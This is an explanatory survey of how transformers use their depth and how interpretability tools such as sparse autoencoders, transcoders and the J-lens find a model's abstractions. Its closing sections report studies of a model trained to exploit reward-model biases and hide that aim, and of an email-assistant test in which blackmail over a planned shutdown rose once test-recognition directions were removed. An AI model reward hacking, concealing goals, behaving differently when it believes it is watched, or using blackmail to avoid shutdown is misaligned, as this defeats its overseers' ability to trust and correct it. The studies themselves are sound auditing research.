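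Moonshot now uses attention residuals in Kimi K3. The company says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure also includes gains from a new attention design, sparser experts and better data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version. This adoption suggests the method is practical, but the benchmark scores and lower loss don't show that later layers now build more on earlier ones.

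### Growing a model from the middle

Another remedy changes how the model is trained but keeps the final architecture the same. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of four of its layers in the middle. They compared an existing method, MIDAS, with their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses slightly different layers to copy. They also tested LayerNorm scaling, which shrinks the input to later layers to slow the growth of the residual stream.

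The results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, were:

| Method | Loss | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models also trained 29% faster. On a task that involves following variable assignments, predictions decoded from layer 18 of the ordinary model were nearly as accurate as its final output, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising through the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, especially on maths.

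LIDAS is probably the most informative of the remedies. It produces models with the same architecture, objective and loss as ordinary training does, yet they use their layers differently and differ in reasoning. How a model uses its depth therefore depends on the path training takes, as well as on the prediction objective and the residual stream.

LayerNorm scaling lowered the depth score, the opposite of its intended effect, but still improved performance on the simple reasoning tasks by almost 10 points. So using later layers more isn't the only way to improve reasoning.

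The grown models also tolerated swaps of whole blocks of middle layers better than the ordinary model did. Swapping blocks should do more damage if later blocks depend on specific results from earlier ones. Kapl and colleagues found that the layers within a block have distinct roles that repeat from block to block, which looks more like running a short program several times than building increasingly abstract concepts.

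### Sparser layers or a wider stream

Muhtar and colleagues try to slow the growth of the stream through sparsity. They use the term broadly, to cover stronger weight decay, longer training texts, keys and values shared between heads, and mixtures of experts that activate only some weights for each token. Each of these was associated with less growth and more effective layers. Combining them raised the average accuracy of a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters by 4.6 points over a naively trained one. These changes affect training in many other ways, so slower growth may not be the reason for the gain.

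Weight decay helped in their experiments, although Csordás and colleagues had suspected that it limited later layers. Both can be true, because weight decay restrains the outputs of early layers as well as late ones.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026) argue in *LayerRoPE* that growth isn't a defect. In 16 pretrained models, they found that the learned factors that rescale a layer's input increase and change direction steadily with depth. They interpret this as a code for the layer's position. Their method makes the code explicit by sharing one set of factors across all layers and using a simple formula to scale and rotate them according to depth. Each layer applies the resulting factors to both its input and its output.

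At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE matched an ordinary transformer's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. Its average accuracy on eight tests was 52.6%, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary model and 51.6% for the best alternative. In a separate test on very narrow models, loss improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, while the ordinary design stopped improving after 256.

With LayerRoPE, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary model, so a large stream isn't the problem in itself. This doesn't refute the dilution argument, which concerns the size of a layer's output relative to the stream. LayerRoPE scales down layers' inputs and scales up their outputs, so the outputs of later layers can remain as large relative to the stream even when the stream is larger.

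All these gains come from the inventors' own experiments. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) retests a wider range of changes to the transformer from 2020 to 2026, and the finding in its title is a reason to be cautious about any single result.

### Evidence for composition

The averaging account applies only to the middle layers. In Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers make similarly large changes, which suggests that they do jobs the other layers don't share. In Llama, skipping a layer in the first half disrupts many later ones, as one would expect if those layers use its results.

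Csordás and colleagues also found direct links between particular layers. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. The effect was small for most pairs but strong for a few, including some far apart in the network. Some of these links carry information from one token to later ones, as induction heads do. Researchers have also traced two-step circuits in Claude models. A few such links could support important abilities without much affecting an average over all layers.

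Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its general knowledge scores but lowered its maths scores. Knowledge questions may need only one or two lookups, while a calculation uses its own intermediate results. The difference fits composition better than averaging, although small errors also do more damage in a calculation, where one wrong digit spoils the answer.

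The middle layers often contain the most useful representations, even though many of them make similar updates. Csordás and colleagues cite a study by Skean and colleagues in which activations from intermediate layers often worked better than the final ones as input for other tasks. The final vector has to produce the next-token probabilities, so late layers may discard information that doesn't help with that or make it harder to extract. Someone looking for the variable for the Colosseum's city in a model like Llama would therefore do better to start near the middle than at the final layer.

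## Whether interpretability finds the model's own abstractions

A researcher who finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent a landmark's city can be wrong in several ways. The direction might track the word "Colosseum" instead of the city. An untrained network might show the same pattern. Or the city might be readable from the activations without affecting the model's answer.

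To rule these out, researchers decode the variable on new inputs, compare the result with a baseline such as a random network, and then run a causal intervention. Othello-GPT's board representation passed such tests, but the researchers already knew which variables to look for. Nobody has a list of the variables to look for in a large language model, so researchers also need a way to find candidates.

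### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Sparse autoencoders suggest candidates without labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes an amount $z_j \ge 0$ of each direction $d_j$ in its dictionary. Leaving out a constant, it rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j$, and training minimises the average of

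$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. It is based on the assumptions that activations are sums of directions and that the largest parts matter most. Leaving out a small component adds little to this error, even if that component determines the model's answer.

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the amounts to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Using this penalty assumes that only a few features are active at once and that the sparsest description matches the variables the model uses. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model has a direction for "Italian" and another, at right angles, for "city", and the word "Rome" activates both with strength 1. With dictionary directions of length 1, two separate entries reconstruct this perfectly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry for "Italian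 city", halfway between them, does the same with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room, minimising the objective favours the merged entry, even if the rest of the network uses the two directions separately.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for every input, found 99.9%.

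When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of them and the other designs found 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones. The test is demanding because many directions share few dimensions. But all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, so the reconstruction score could not be used to tell which had found more of the features.

### Readable features in random networks

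Besides reconstruction, researchers commonly measure whether people can make sense of the features, and they often automate this. They give a language model texts in which a feature is active, and it generates an explanation of the feature. They then give it examples with some tokens marked, and it uses the explanation to predict which marks fit the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding scored close to chance.

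A random network still carries information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find easily explained features in it, such as one for the word "of". Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Training therefore changed the features as one would expect if they became more abstract, but the standard score didn't reflect this change.

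Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either its dictionary directions or the patterns that activate its entries at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to full training:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
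| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single entries to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because editing is supposed to be a stricter test than reading. However, the baseline that came closest on reconstruction was only partly random. Training could move each direction until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. That is far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline could learn a lot. The comparison shows that high scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries contain nothing real.

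### Different dictionaries for the same model

If an autoencoder finds the model's own features, training it again should give the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this by changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features between seeds. TopK, which recovered the most features in the artificial test, was less consistent across seeds than the older design with the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

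The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict tokens. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

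The unstable features also reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. A subspace may therefore belong to the model while the axes within it come from the autoencoder, just as two maps can describe the same ground with different axes. If so, a group of related features is a safer unit of analysis than a single feature.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such groups and tested them by intervention. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million sparse features. This lets researchers trace how one feature contributes to another and to the output. Error terms account for the difference between the imitation and the original. The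 method reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the traced circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals.

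They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain. The test also avoids the weakness of the readability scores, because a random network has no correct answers to redirect. A different seed might have split Texas into different features, but replacing the whole group makes the result depend less on the split.

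The circuit also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues intervene by fixing activations up to a chosen layer. This guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before that layer, so those effects are not independent confirmation. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer.

Their work on addition gives clearer evidence of reuse. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, both in sums such as 36 + 59 and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same variable in explicit sums and in text where the addition is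 only implied, as the definition of an abstraction requires.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Intervening on the features for the planned words at other positions did not change the last word.

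The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted "like", which sets up the comparison. These features are useful mainly for tokens several places ahead, which fits the pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues describe.

In 25 other poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" and reported that the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of these lines no longer rhymed, such as one that ended in "green" after a first line ending in "light". The injections show that the features can control how a line ends, but the suppression experiment is better evidence of what they do when the model writes normally.

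Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Of all the prompts they tried, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter, and the published examples come from these successes. Even these examples explain only a small part of what happens in the model. For the other prompts, it is unclear how often the model had a simple mechanism that the method missed.

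### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for abstractions without training a dictionary. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate how a small change in the activation affects the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

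The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then decodes the result with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. Usually, only a few of these directions are strong in any one activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such sparse combinations, typically of up to 25 directions, the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose, a small shared store that many processes in the brain can read.

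Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

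Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. Then they split each probe into the part inside the J-space, which usually contained 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping each part gave these results:

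| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because Gurnee and colleagues define its directions by their average effect on the output. But the model wrote the number of legs an ant has, whereas a direct push towards the word "ant" would have made it write "ant", so later layers must have used the animal to find the number.

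The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so a sparse autoencoder that explained 85% of the variance could in principle miss the J-space entirely. This is a practical reason to distrust reconstruction error as a measure of importance.

### One variable, several uses

If the model reuses a variable for "France", the same edit should change its answers to different kinds of questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China and got China's capital, language and continent from prompts about France. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the most likely one, rising to 101 when the swaps were applied at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number-word swaps worked poorly. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form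 that doesn't match the directions for their names.

A second experiment shows that a variable can be readable in a model even when the model doesn't use it for the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text or spot a sentence in another language. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French and, asked for an author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still spotted an inserted French sentence. The model seems to represent the language in at least two forms, one for answering questions and another for writing, which resembles the fracture Kumar and colleagues describe.

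To test more generally which tasks depend on the J-space, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge tests. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

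The lens also gives an example of composition across layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5's middle and late layers show 21, then 42, then 49. Separate patching experiments confirmed that the intermediate values matter at those depths.

The J-lens can name only concepts that have single-token names, and it lists words without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could reflect the fact that spiders have eight legs, or three unrelated thoughts about spiders. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The main results also come from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The Hugging Face post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, but testing the claims about reasoning requires repeating the swap and removal experiments on a larger scale.

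### Finding and correcting bad behaviour

An interpretable feature is useful in practice if it helps someone find or fix a problem that simpler methods would miss. Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record here. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which the autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks or generalised poorly. When people already know what property they are looking for, a linear probe is hard to beat because it trains directly on labelled examples. Features are more likely to help when people don't yet know what the problem is.

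Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the chat formatting. When the model wrote a poem, it tended to add a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

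Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top J-lens words in the same kind of model, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when they used the logit lens on the model that had it. But they were checking for two words they already knew were relevant. An auditor who didn't know this would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

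Talking to the model is a reasonable baseline. When asked for a one-line poem, it added the rhyme about its own work around 85% of the time, so an auditor would soon notice something odd without looking inside. The features help connect this habit with others, such as recommending chocolate in soup. But most of the chocolate effect came from pathways that didn't involve the bias features, so removing the general aim wouldn't necessarily remove every habit that training had produced.

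In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13.

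Here too, reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to show, in most runs, that it recognised the test. The intervention adds an estimate of what the model might do if it didn't recognise the test, which its answers and written reasoning could not provide. But removing so many directions may have disturbed other processing, so the 7% blackmail rate is at best a rough estimate.

They tried to correct a model with ordinary fine-tuning. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. The model behaved more honestly in later tests, even though it was never asked to reflect in them. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test with hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

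Removing J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the retrained model's first score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. This suggests that the new representations caused most of the retrained model's improvement. On the second test, the removal raised the retrained model's score to 0.23 but also raised the original's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the rise was probably due to general damage. The method came from the theory of the J-space, but it can be used without the J-lens. Comparing it with the same amount of direct training on honest answers would show whether it has a practical advantage.

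### Training for readable circuits

OpenAI has tried another approach, training weight-sparse transformers in which most weights are forced to zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, so people can trace the circuit for a task more easily. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, produce a sparse description of a network that has already been trained.

Such models can show that next-token prediction is compatible with readable circuits, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary transformers. A sparse and an ordinary transformer could produce the same output in different ways, as the two skull networks do. Researchers therefore have to treat a circuit found in a sparse model as a hypothesis about an ordinary model and test it there by intervention.

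### Features from later training

The Claude models in these experiments are chat models, which first learned to predict text and were then trained further on conversations and on feedback about their answers. Some of their abstractions come from this later training. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe a general feature for "harmful requests" that formed during fine-tuning and combines features for particular kinds of harm that the model had already learned from next-token prediction.

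Gurnee and colleagues compared a chat model with the base model it was built from. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the chat model was still processing this sentence, its J-lens words included "unsafe" and "dangerous". The base model's were "pain", "now" and "feels", although the two models wrote similar replies. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the chat model's words changed to "safely" and "safe".

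The base model has to predict the user's next word, and a safety assessment helps little with that. Later training covers only the assistant's replies, so the chat model can use the user's text to prepare its answer. The models differ in when they represent such reactions, since the base model also represented them once its own reply began.

The model probably learned the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin more from pretraining than from later training, because ordinary text contains many facts about cities and states. But Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps only in the finished chat model. Someone would have to repeat the Texas and California swap on the base model to show that next-token prediction produced them.
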